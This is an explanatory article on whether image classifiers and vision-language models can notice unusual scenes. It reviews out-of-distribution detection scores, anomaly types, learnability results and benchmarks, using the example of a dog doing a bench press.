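# Can image recognition systems notice that a scene is unusual?

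## What it means to notice that a scene is unusual

Image recognition is the use of artificial intelligence to identify what a picture shows. The classic tool is the image classifier, a neural network that scores an image against a fixed list of labels such as "beagle" or "teapot". More recent vision-language models learn from images and text together, and some of them answer questions about a picture in ordinary sentences. Both kinds of system name everyday objects well. Researchers separately study whether they can also detect that a scene as a whole is unusual, under headings such as anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection.

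A photograph might show a dog lying on its back on a weight bench in a gym, pushing a barbell up with its front paws. Dogs and barbells are both common in photographs, and a network may well name both. The scene is unusual because the dog is lifting the barbell, and neither label includes that.

### Five tasks

To ask whether a system "noticed" the bench-pressing dog is to ask about at least five different tasks:

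1. naming a dog in an ordinary picture;
2. naming this dog, in spite of the gym;
3. detecting that the picture differs from the training data;
4. judging that the scene is odd;
5. saying so unprompted, and explaining what is odd about it.

A system can do any of these and fail at the next. A network that recognises dogs in parks and living rooms may miss a dog under a barbell, because the grass and the sofa may have contributed to its score for "dog". Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, list contextual cues, texture and customary pose among the properties that classifiers fit too closely. Saleh, Elgammal and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a Taxonomy and Computational Models of Abnormalities in Images*, tested five networks of the time on 1,001 abnormal pictures. The networks' top guess was wrong for 75 to 78 percent of them, compared with roughly 30 to 40 percent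 of ordinary test pictures. However, the collection includes misshapen and oddly coloured objects as well as odd settings, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the setting.

Recognising an object correctly despite the gym can make it harder to detect that the scene is unusual. Ahmed and Courville give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. The picture is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but the bed is still a bed for a system that recognises objects, and they argue that wanting that system to be less certain means wanting it to be biased. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) reaches much the same conclusion about rare and difficult driving situations. A familiar object in a strange place behaves like an unknown object if the model depends on location, and is "no corner case at all" if the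 model ignores location. An object recogniser that is completely unaffected by the gym therefore produces a label that gives no sign of the gym.

A picture can also differ from the training data without being odd. Every street at night is new to a network that learned only from daytime photographs, but no passer-by would call the street strange. An odd picture can also match the training data. If the data include a few hundred joke pictures of dogs lifting weights, a picture of a bench-pressing dog matches them, even though dogs do not lift weights. Whether a scene counts as normal or unusual depends on the reference distribution, the collection of cases it is compared with. Schmidt and colleagues point to a published scheme that classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although existing automated driving systems from BMW and Daimler operate exclusively in traffic jams. *Out of Context*, a 2026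 paper on anomaly detection, argues more generally that a fixed reference distribution is poorly suited to telling abnormal behaviour from a mere change of circumstances.

A model may point out that a scene is unusual only when prompted. The question "What is strange about this picture?" implies that something is strange, and a model that answers it well may still write only "a dog in a gym" when asked for a caption. A model can also explain the oddity wrongly, for instance by correctly flagging the dog but citing the lighting as the reason.

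### From pixels to probabilities

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, a typical classifier of the years around 2018. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values, or about 150,000 numbers in total. The network processes these numbers through many layers of small filters. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood of the previous layer's output, so early filters respond to things like edges and later ones to larger patterns. The grid shrinks from 112 by 112 positions to 7 by 7 as the image passes through the layers. In the 50-layer version, each of the final 49 positions holds 2,048 numbers, and the network averages them across positions to produce a single list of 2,048 numbers that represents the whole image. This list is called the embedding, and images with similar content tend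 to have similar embeddings.

The averaging step matters in the dog example because it discards the position of each response. Some information about the arrangement may remain, since each response at that depth depends on a large part of the picture, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

A last layer turns the embedding into one score per label. These scores are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

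pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a classifier has only three labels, with logits of 9 for "Labrador", 7 for "barbell" and 1 for "tench" (a fish), softmax gives the Labrador a probability of 88 percent, the barbell 12 percent and the tench almost nothing. Raising the Labrador's logit from 9 to 11 increases its probability to 98 percent. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many of the high-confidence errors that classifiers make to the fast-growing exponential function in softmax. When they fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, the digit it rated most likely had an average probability of 91 percent. The probabilities have to add up to one, so the network divides 100 percent among the digits even when the image contains no digit.

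The list of labels sets a harder limit. ImageNet, the standard collection for training such classifiers, has 1,000 labels and about 1.28 million training images. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* gives the whole list, which includes 118 breeds of dog, "barbell" and "dumbbell". The list has no entry for a gym, a bench press or "strange". The best available answer for the bench-pressing dog is therefore the right breed, or perhaps "barbell". Training doesn't reward anything further, because a beagle at a desk and a beagle on a lawn are both labeled "beagle".

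Adding a "strange" label to a classifier's existing 1,000 would be an awkward fix, because networks learn a label from examples and strange pictures have little in common. Saleh and colleagues asked four people to explain in their own words why pictures looked abnormal, and drew 21 reasons from their answers. Sixty online annotators then applied these reasons to the full collection, with six annotators for each picture. The reasons ranged from a missing part or a weird material to "strange event happening in the scene", and fell into three clusters, centred on the object, its context and the scene. The bench-pressing dog would plausibly collect votes in all three. In a plain classifier, such oddity can appear only as a side effect, such as a low top probability or an embedding far from those of the training images.

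Vision-language models let the user choose the labels after training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) presents CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP computes an embedding for each image and each text, and training moves the two embeddings closer together when they belong to the same pair. To label an image, the user writes candidate captions, and the model scores how well each one fits. The captions can include "a dog doing a bench press" or "a strange photograph", but somebody has to think of them first.

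Other vision-language models generate text. They typically cut the image into patches, compute an embedding for each, and feed these to a language model together with the user's question. The language model then produces an answer piece by piece. It can produce the sentence "a dog is bench-pressing, which dogs do not do", though this does not mean it is likely to.

### Kinds of shift and kinds of anomaly

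An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the reference data, which is usually the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) writes the distribution as P(X, Y), where X is the image and Y its label, and distinguishes two kinds of change. Under covariate shift, only P(X) changes, so things look different but the classes stay the same. Under semantic shift, new classes change P(Y), and their images change P(X) too. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the examples of a drive at night, which is a covariate shift for a system trained on daytime images, and a bicycle, which is a semantic shift for a system with no bicycle category.

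The bench-pressing dog doesn't fit well under either heading. Yang and colleagues require that OOD images share no labels with the training data, and they say most of the field uses the term this way. The dog's breed is on the label list, so by that rule the image is in-distribution. The light, camera and style are also normal. One could argue that the image has a very low P(X) and so formally counts as covariate shift, but that heading normally covers changes that a good classifier should ignore.

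*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) has an older but more useful division of anomalies into three types. A point anomaly is a single case that stands out from the rest of the data. A contextual anomaly is anomalous in one context but normal in another. For example, a weekly shopping bill of $1,000 from someone who usually spends $100 is normal at Christmas but suspicious in July. A collective anomaly is a group of related cases that are anomalous together, though each may be normal on its own.

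Research on driving has examples of all three kinds of anomaly. An unfamiliar animal in front of the car is a point anomaly. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) gives a tree in the middle of the street as an example of a contextual anomaly, and a demonstration as an example of a collective one, because the pedestrians are ordinary but there are unusually many of them.

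The dog on the weight bench is a contextual anomaly. Chandola and colleagues define this type by dividing each case's attributes into those that fix the context and those that describe behaviour within it, and they say that whoever poses the problem must specify the context. Here the context could be the weight bench and the behavioural attribute the species of the lifter, or the context could be "dog" and the behavioural attribute what the animal is doing. The picture is anomalous under either choice. Yang and colleagues omit contextual anomalies from their survey and concentrate on point anomalies, which they consider more popular in practical applications and sufficient to show how the detection tasks differ.

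A system can notice that the tree in the street is unusual by recognizing the object and the place, but the dog in the gym requires more. One photograph could show a man on the bench pressing the bar while his dog lies on the floor beside him, and another could show the same scene with the man and the dog swapped. Only the second is odd, but a list of the objects and the setting would be the same for both. To tell them apart, a system must also recognize where each thing is and what it is doing to the others.

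In *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Stricker and Rambach (2026) argue that some image embeddings make it impossible to detect when an object is in an unusual setting. For example, a runner is normal on a track but unusual on a highway. If a network blends the runner and the surroundings into a single embedding that is identical for both pictures, any detector that uses only that embedding must give both the same verdict, and one verdict will be wrong. The argument is sound, but it applies only where an embedding really does merge the two cases, and how often trained networks do this has to be measured.

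### Scoring a detector

A detector usually scores each image for how unusual it is, and the user picks a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Researchers mostly summarise performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain it as the probability that a random positive case (here an unusual image) gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

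Suppose four ordinary gym pictures score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three odd pictures score 0.3 (the bench-pressing dog), 0.7 (a car on a roof) and 0.9 (an elephant in a living room). There are twelve ways to pair an odd picture with an ordinary one. The odd picture scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83.

The false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection is a stricter measure. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, define it as the share of normal images that raise an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the anomalies. With only three odd pictures, that means catching all three, so the threshold has to drop to the dog's score of 0.3. The ordinary photographs at 0.4 and 0.6 then also raise alarms, for a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. A single hard case can therefore give a detector a high false-alarm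 rate even if its AUROC is respectable.

Papers abbreviate this measure to FPR95, but some use the abbreviation for the opposite measure. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), FPR95 is the share of unusual images that pass as normal when the detector accepts 95 percent of the normal ones. For the seven pictures above, that share is one in three, and the picture that passes is again the dog.

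Neither number reflects how rare odd scenes are. Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one anomaly for every five normal images. Suppose instead that one image in a thousand is odd. Over 100,000 images, a detector that catches 95 percent of the odd ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the ordinary ones will flag 95 odd images and 4,995 ordinary ones, so about one alarm in 54 is real. For this reason, Ahmed and Courville replace the AUROC with a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

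### Classifiers of 2018 and multimodal models of 2026

Whether an image recognition system can notice that a scene is unusual may depend a good deal on when it was built. A classifier from 2018 can output only a thousand probabilities, and it was trained on photographs labeled with one noun each. A multimodal model from 2026, which handles text as well as images, can describe what is odd about a scene. Its training text also contains a great deal about what dogs do and what gyms are for, including captions that people wrote because a picture was funny.

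That breadth makes one of the five tasks harder to pose. Anyone can inspect the training images of a classifier trained on ImageNet and check whether they include a bench-pressing dog. Developers of the large multimodal models rarely publish their training data, and a collection that large may well include one, so "differs from the training data" is much less useful as a test. The measures also change, because these models answer in sentences, which have no threshold to adjust. Experimenters mostly count correct answers or compare the model's explanation with a person's.

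## Theory: what confidence, distance and likelihood can reveal

Most detectors of unusual images compute a single score from a trained network's logits or embedding. Others use a generative model to estimate how probable the image itself is. Researchers usually define these scores so that a high value means "normal", and the detector flags any image that scores below a threshold.

### Scores from the logits

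The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It is the probability of the network's top label:

S(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ

A low value means that the network does not clearly favor one label. The method uses the values only to rank images, because the digit classifier's response to random noise shows that they are not literal degrees of confidence. Foreign images tend to get lower values than ordinary ones, even when both values are high.

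Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score based on the sum in the softmax denominator:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Low energy indicates a normal image. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax discards the logits' overall level. Liu and colleagues give the example of a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its top probabilities were 1.0 for a test photograph from the same dataset and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, which barely distinguish the two images. Their energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

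The two scores are closely related:

log(maxᵢ pᵢ) = E(x) + maxᵢ zᵢ

Familiar images tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit. The log of softmax confidence is the sum of energy and the top logit, so these two effects partly cancel, which is why Liu and colleagues consider softmax confidence a biased score.

Suppose that a classifier with 1,000 labels gives the bench-pressing dog a logit of 9 for its breed, 8 for "barbell" and 0 for everything else. The exponentials are about 8,103 for the dog, 2,981 for the barbell and 1 for each of the other 998 labels, for a total of 12,082. The top probability is 8,103 / 12,082, or 0.67, and the energy is −log 12,082, or −9.40. The same calculation for two other pictures gives:

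| Picture | Logits | Top probability | Top logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog alone | dog 9, rest 0 | 0.89 | 9 | −9.12 |
| Dog with barbell | dog 9, barbell 8, rest 0 | 0.67 | 9 | −9.40 |
| Dog with tennis ball | dog 9, tennis ball 8, rest 0 | 0.67 | 9 | −9.40 |

An image of a dog with a barbell looks more unusual than one of the dog alone when scored by softmax confidence, because the barbell class takes a share of the probability. It looks more normal when scored by energy, because the barbell's logit adds to the total. The top logit, which some researchers use as a score on its own, is the same for both images.

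The tennis ball is a bigger problem, because a dog with a ball is a very ordinary picture and yet all three scores are the same as for the barbell. The formulas treat the labels as interchangeable, so no threshold can separate the two pictures. A real network's logits would be less neat. The dog's odd posture might well lower the logit for its breed, which would reduce the softmax confidence. But that drop would only reflect difficulty in recognising the dog, and a better recogniser would show less of it.

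Some classifiers can give one picture several labels, and they have the same problem. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, add up one energy term per label:

J(x) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(zᵢ))

A label with a strongly negative logit adds almost nothing to the sum, and a label with a large positive logit adds roughly its logit. If the absent labels all have strongly negative logits, the dog alone scores about 9 and the dog with the barbell about 17. A higher score means more normal, so the dog with the barbell counts as more normal than the dog alone. Wang and colleagues designed the score to find images that contain none of the known labels, and for that purpose several strong labels are good evidence that an image is in-distribution. They interpret the sum as a joint likelihood by assuming that the labels are independent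 given the image, though they note that the method works without this assumption. Either way, no term in the sum depends on a pair of labels, so the score cannot reflect that dogs and barbells rarely appear together.

### Distances between embeddings

The embedding holds more information than the logits, and a detector can measure how far a new embedding lies from those of the training images. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) does this with the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

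M(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the embedding of the image, μ_c is the average embedding of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix that describes how embeddings spread around their class averages. The inverse of Σ gives less weight to distance in directions where embeddings vary a lot. For example, if a two-dimensional embedding has a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, an image 2 units from the class average along the first axis has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, while an image 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16.

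The full method first changes the pixels slightly to bring the image closer to its nearest class. It then computes the distance at each layer of the network and combines these distances with a small logistic regression.

Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of the classes. The detector stores the training embeddings and measures the distance from the new image's embedding to, say, the 50th closest. If the training data contain ten joke photographs of bench-pressing dogs, a detector that checks only the closest neighbour could score another one as normal, but ten are too few to cause this on their own when it checks the 50th.

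Either distance can flag the dog in the gym only if the gym setting moves the image's embedding away from those of other dog images. Even then, a large distance doesn't identify its cause, since an unusual camera angle might produce the same value.

### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model estimates the probability density p(x) of an image, so it might detect unusual images by flagging those with a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, a model that turns an image into noise through a series of reversible steps and can therefore compute the density exactly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, and tested it on photographs of house numbers.

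The house numbers got the higher density. Researchers report these densities in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. The CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300 in density.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with models trained on faces or on ImageNet and tested on house numbers. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density. The researchers at first suspected one term in Glow's density formula, which measures how much the model stretches the space around an image, but the reversal persisted when they held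 that term constant. In this simpler case, they attribute the reversal to the location and variance of the data and the curvature of the model's density.

A simple bell curve shows how variance can have this effect. Suppose a model treats 3,072 numbers as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest where every number is exactly average, which for an image might be a uniform grey. Random draws practically never land there, because their distance from the centre is almost always close to √3,072, or about 55. The grey image therefore has a higher density than nearly every image the model would generate.

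One proposed remedy is to test whether an image is typical of the model's output, rather than whether its density is high. The grey image fails if the test measures distance from the centre, which is 0 for the grey image and about 55 for typical draws. But it passes if the test measures the average of the 3,072 numbers, which is close to 0 for both. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* to argue that typicality depends on what one chooses to measure.

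Even an accurate density would be a weak signal that a scene is odd. Suppose that one gym photograph in a million shows a dog lifting the bar. Under a perfect model, this rarity adds about 20 bits to the photograph's encoding, because 2 to the power of 20 is about a million. Even a tiny CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 10,600 bits to encode at 3.46 bits per dimension. A slightly plainer gym wall could easily remove 20 bits and offset the dog's effect.

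### The argument that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that changing the formula will not fix these detectors, because users want to know whether an image comes from a different distribution, and the scores don't measure that. Logit scores measure how uncertain the network's choice of label is, and distance scores measure how far the image's embedding is from the training embeddings. Images from a different distribution often do produce uncertain labels or distant embeddings, but nothing in the training ensures that they will.

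In one experiment, Li and colleagues used a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95 percent accuracy. It had no reason to learn the difference between cats and dogs, and its embeddings of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. A smaller network that had learned only cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

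Networks can also be uncertain about ordinary images. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its classes, and networks are less certain about these than about others, though they are in-distribution by any definition. When Li and colleagues used logit scores to separate these multi-class photographs from images of classes outside ImageNet's list, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The image of the dog with the tennis ball is also multi-class, so a detector that flags the bench-pressing dog because confidence is low will probably flag many dogs with toys.

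Li and colleagues also tested whether the information was missing from the embeddings or the detectors were failing to use it. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings of both normal and OOD images, which a real detector could not do because it has no OOD images to train on. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the harder sets, and they call the remaining error irreducible. That term seems slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate the same embeddings better.

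A second source of error was that most directions in the embedding are irrelevant to any given anomaly. Keeping only the directions that best separated a particular OOD set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set could make detection worse on others, so a designer who doesn't know which anomalies to expect can't choose the directions in advance.

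Researchers have proposed many improvements, and Li and colleagues examine the main ones:

- **Hybrid scores** combine logits with distances. This helps on some test sets. But the network computes its logits from the embedding, so if a dog and a cat have the same embedding, they have the same logits as well.
- **Outlier exposure** adds a set of outlier images to the training and teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over the labels for them. It improved the detection of most new classes. It also cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar classes that looked different from the training images.
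- **An extra "other" label** works if the training examples of "other" resemble the anomalies that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It correctly put bottles and cans under "other", but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Bayesian methods and ensembles** estimate how uncertain the network's own parameters are. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow. With unlimited normal data it would disappear, though unusual images would still exist.
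- **Scale** helps, because larger models trained on more varied images learn more features. Even so, the oracle's error was still above 5 percent for the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 that had learned from internet-scale data without labels. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle.

Outlier exposure would be especially unsuitable for the dog in the gym. The picture does contain a dog, so training the network to be unsure about the picture would teach it to be unsure about dogs near gym equipment.

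Their objection to generative models is that p(x) is the wrong quantity even if the model estimates it perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image is OOD depends on a ratio:

p(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x)

The numerator is the probability of the image among the anomalies, and a model of normal images contains no information about that. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers instead of images. Normal cases come from a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies from one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The perfect model of the normal cases is centred on 0, and its density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it describe the normal cases very badly, but the AUROC rises towards 0.92. The displaced model works better because it ranks larger numbers as more suspicious, and the anomalies happen to lie on that side. The perfect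 model also flags large negative numbers, which are almost always normal.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) largely supports this argument. Balachandran tested detectors in 19 settings, using measurements of how a network's embedding shifts when parts of the network are switched off. A linear classifier trained on labelled normal and OOD inputs separated the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector trained only on normal inputs performed as well.

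Balachandran also traced one detector's failure to a flaw in the test. The detector, used on scanned documents, had an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than chance. The test counted memos as OOD, although the network had trained on memos and the detector's normal data included them. After he removed memos from both, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Some apparent failures of these scores may therefore come from badly built tests. A test that counts dogs in gyms as OOD for a network trained on dogs would run a similar risk, because the detector could correctly score the dog as familiar.

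Li and colleagues show that these scores can fail in ways that tuning won't fix, but not how often this happens. They acknowledge that such detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. A score that doesn't measure quite the right thing can still be useful if it correlates with the right thing for the images at hand. There is little reason to expect such a correlation for the bench-pressing dog, because in the logit example an ordinary picture gets the same scores.

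### When detection is learnable at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use statistical learning theory to study the more general question of whether any algorithm could learn OOD detection from normal data alone. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends a 2022 conference paper. They call the task learnable if some algorithm, trained only on normal examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as its training set grows. The algorithm must do this for every combination of normal and OOD distributions under consideration.

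The task is not learnable in general. The first obstacle is that normal images and anomalies can overlap. Suppose that pictures of dogs in gyms appear in both groups. The best label for such a picture then depends on how common it is in each group. The training data contain no information about the anomalies, so two situations that require opposite labels can produce the same training set.

Even if normal and OOD images never overlap, detection may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition. But a 224-by-224 colour image consists of roughly 150,000 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. The guarantee holds as the training set grows without limit,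 so we can infer little from it about detection with a training set of a million images.

Their more encouraging result is that detection is learnable when the OOD images clearly differ from the normal ones in both label and style. A photograph of a dog in a gym differs in neither, so this result doesn't cover it. They conclude that a single algorithm should not be expected to work everywhere, and that different situations need different detectors.

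Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. In learning theory, uniform learnability requires one training-set size that is enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the size vary by case. Several of the earlier negative results become positive under the non-uniform requirement, which is weaker. Detection is then possible in more situations, but a user who doesn't know which case applies may not know how much data is enough.

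### Ignoring the gym and noticing it

This theory leaves open which differences should count. Ahmed and Courville hold that the answer depends on the task, and that OOD detection without a stated task is too broad to mean much. In their example of a bed in a kitchen, an object recogniser should be no less certain of the bed. But it should flag an unknown species, or split its probability evenly between "lion" and "tiger" for a liger, a cross between the two.

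A developer who follows this advice will train the recogniser to ignore the gym. That could conceivably remove all information about the gym from the embedding, and the system would then be unable to notice that the dog is in the wrong place.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove that something like this happens in an idealised network. They consider training images that all come from one domain, such as X-rays. Each image x has class features, which determine its label y, and domain features x_d, which are independent of the class features. Training chooses an embedding z that minimises

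L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises everything the embedding retains about the image, and the second rewards whatever helps to predict the label. Every training image is an X-ray, so "this is an X-ray" never helps to distinguish one disease from another. Retaining it adds to the penalty and earns nothing. The best embedding therefore drops it completely, which means that I(x_d; z) = 0. A photograph of a handwritten digit may then pass as an X-ray, because the embedding no longer records what kind of image it is.

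The theorem is about domains, but the same reasoning applies to the settings of objects. If a training set showed every breed of dog equally often in every setting, knowing the setting would not help predict the breed, and an ideal compressor would discard the setting.

Ordinary classification training has no explicit penalty for retaining extra information, and Yang, Kar and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. Their measurements suggest that it doesn't. A ResNet they fine-tuned on single-domain data had an average FPR95 of 38.9 percent for images from foreign domains, whereas a score with no information would have an FPR95 of 95 percent. The ResNet therefore retained quite a lot of usable information, although a detector that used an off-the-shelf DINOv2 embedding did much better, with an FPR95 of 0.9 percent.

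The DINOv2 embedding had the opposite weakness. Its FPR95 on new classes from within the domain was 79.7 percent, because it had never learned the domain's fine distinctions. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore use both networks. DINOv2 first checks whether an image belongs to the domain, using the distance to its 50th nearest training image. If the image belongs, the specialised network checks whether it is from a known class.

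A system for detecting odd scenes could divide the work in a similar way. One output would name the breed, and would give the same answer in a park and in a gym. Another would describe the setting and what the dog is doing. A third would score how well the dog, the setting and the activity fit together. The system could then flag a dog in a gym as unusual without lowering its confidence in the breed. The two tasks would conflict only if a developer used a single number for both, or trained all the outputs on one embedding that had already lost the information about the gym.

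The outputs may not need entirely separate networks. Ahmed and Courville trained classifiers on a second task, predicting how far an image had been rotated. The two tasks shared most of the network, and training minimised a weighted sum of their errors. On one collection of photographs, classification accuracy rose from 85.5 to 89.0 percent, and detection of unfamiliar classes also improved. The anomalies were new objects rather than familiar objects in strange places, so the experiment shows only that a second task needn't harm the first.

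### Choosing a reference distribution

To train the third output, which scores how well things fit together, someone must decide which combinations count as normal. The theory is little help with that decision.

Li and colleagues point out that every new image differs in some way from every image in the training data. A detector should respond only to the differences that matter, so they recommend modelling a simplified description of the image instead of the image itself. In their example, a collection has equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. Each dog breed is therefore 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that tracks breeds will rate a typical dog as 100 times more unusual than a typical cat. A model that tracks only "dog" and "cat" avoids this, but the right description depends on the user's purpose.

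A suitable description of the bench-pressing dog would include the species and the activity but leave out the breed and the colour of the bench. A coarser description, such as "dog, barbell, gym", would also fit an ordinary picture of a man lifting weights beside his dog. If the description is too detailed, no two gym photographs match, so all of them look new.

The user must also choose which collection to compare the picture with. A dog asleep by the front desk is an anomaly in a year of footage from the gym's own camera, as any dog would be. Among photographs of dogs, the gym is unusual but the sleeping is not. The first comparison may be right for a security company, but it would be useless to someone sorting funny pictures.

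When a model has learned from a large part of the web, its training data are a poor default reference for what is normal. They include holiday photographs, advertisements, film stills and drawings, so almost any picture resembles something in them. They also aren't a fair sample of the world. People often post a picture because it is odd, so dogs doing human things are probably much more common online than in life. A detector that compared pictures with the whole web could rate a dog lifting weights as more normal than an ordinary photograph of a drainpipe.

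The forum post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights* proposes a test that needs no reference data. It criticizes published methods for either requiring a dataset or amounting to a check for low confidence. The proposed test changes the input slightly and measures how much the network's internal response changes. The idea is that a network represents familiar kinds of input in more detail, so a larger change suggests a more familiar input. The examples include photographs with scribbles drawn over them. A commenter objected that, even within the normal data, the response could change quickly in some places and slowly in others, which would break the measure. Even if the method works, it can only reveal what the network is tuned to, which for a web-trained model may include plenty of strange pictures.

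Having seen strange pictures in training may help a model recognize them. Li and colleagues compared 54 models on telling ImageNet's 1,000 classes from classes outside the list. The models that had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which included those outside classes, had a markedly higher AUROC, though they were hardly any better at classifying the 1,000. They could distinguish the outside classes because they had already learned what those classes look like. The same could be true of odd scenes, and a model that has seen captioned jokes about weightlifting dogs may identify such a picture as a joke more easily than a model that has never seen any such jokes.

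## Measurements of out-of-distribution detectors on photographs

To test a detector, researchers usually start with a classifier trained on one set of classes. They mix test photographs of those classes with images from another collection and measure how well the detector's score separates the two groups. A typical test pairs CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles with images of house numbers, or ImageNet photographs with images of textures, plants or landscapes.

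The images from the other collection should show none of the classes the classifier was trained on. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as OOD only if it shows none of them, even in the background. This rule excludes the bench-pressing dog. A careful researcher would delete the picture from the OOD images, and a detector that flagged it among the ordinary photographs would lose points for a false alarm.

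### Visual and semantic similarity

Some standard dataset pairings became too easy to be informative. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, had reached an AUROC of over 0.995 at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. House numbers differ from photographs of animals in both appearance and meaning, so a detector can pass this test using appearance alone.

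Mukhoti and colleagues therefore separate similarity in appearance from similarity in class. "Shifted" images show the same classes as the training data but look different, which is called covariate shift. "Near OOD" images look like the training data but show different classes, and "far OOD" images differ in both. To get harder test images, they trained one generative network to change how photographs look without changing their class, and another to produce images that resemble the training photographs but belong to no known class. Leading detectors did consistently worse on these images than on the standard pairings, though the models that did best on one kind of test also tended to do best on the other.

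For the second network, Mukhoti and colleagues measured whether an image belonged to a known class by how much several classifiers disagreed about it. An image therefore counts as "different in meaning" to the extent that these classifiers disagree. Their scheme also equates meaning with the class label, so the bench-pressing dog would again count as in-distribution.

### Unknown objects with confident labels

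Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a harder test from real photographs. They took a larger version of ImageNet, removed the 1,000 standard classes, and kept images that a ResNet-50 still confidently assigned to one of those classes. They made the final selection of 2,000 images by hand and called the set ImageNet-O.

The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds. Chance on this test is 16.7 percent, because one image in six is an anomaly. Softmax confidence from a ResNet-50 scored 16.2 percent, a failure to be expected because the researchers had chosen images that fooled a ResNet-50. The results for other networks are more informative, and they were little better. A ResNet-152 scored 18.0 percent, and a vision transformer 24.8 percent.

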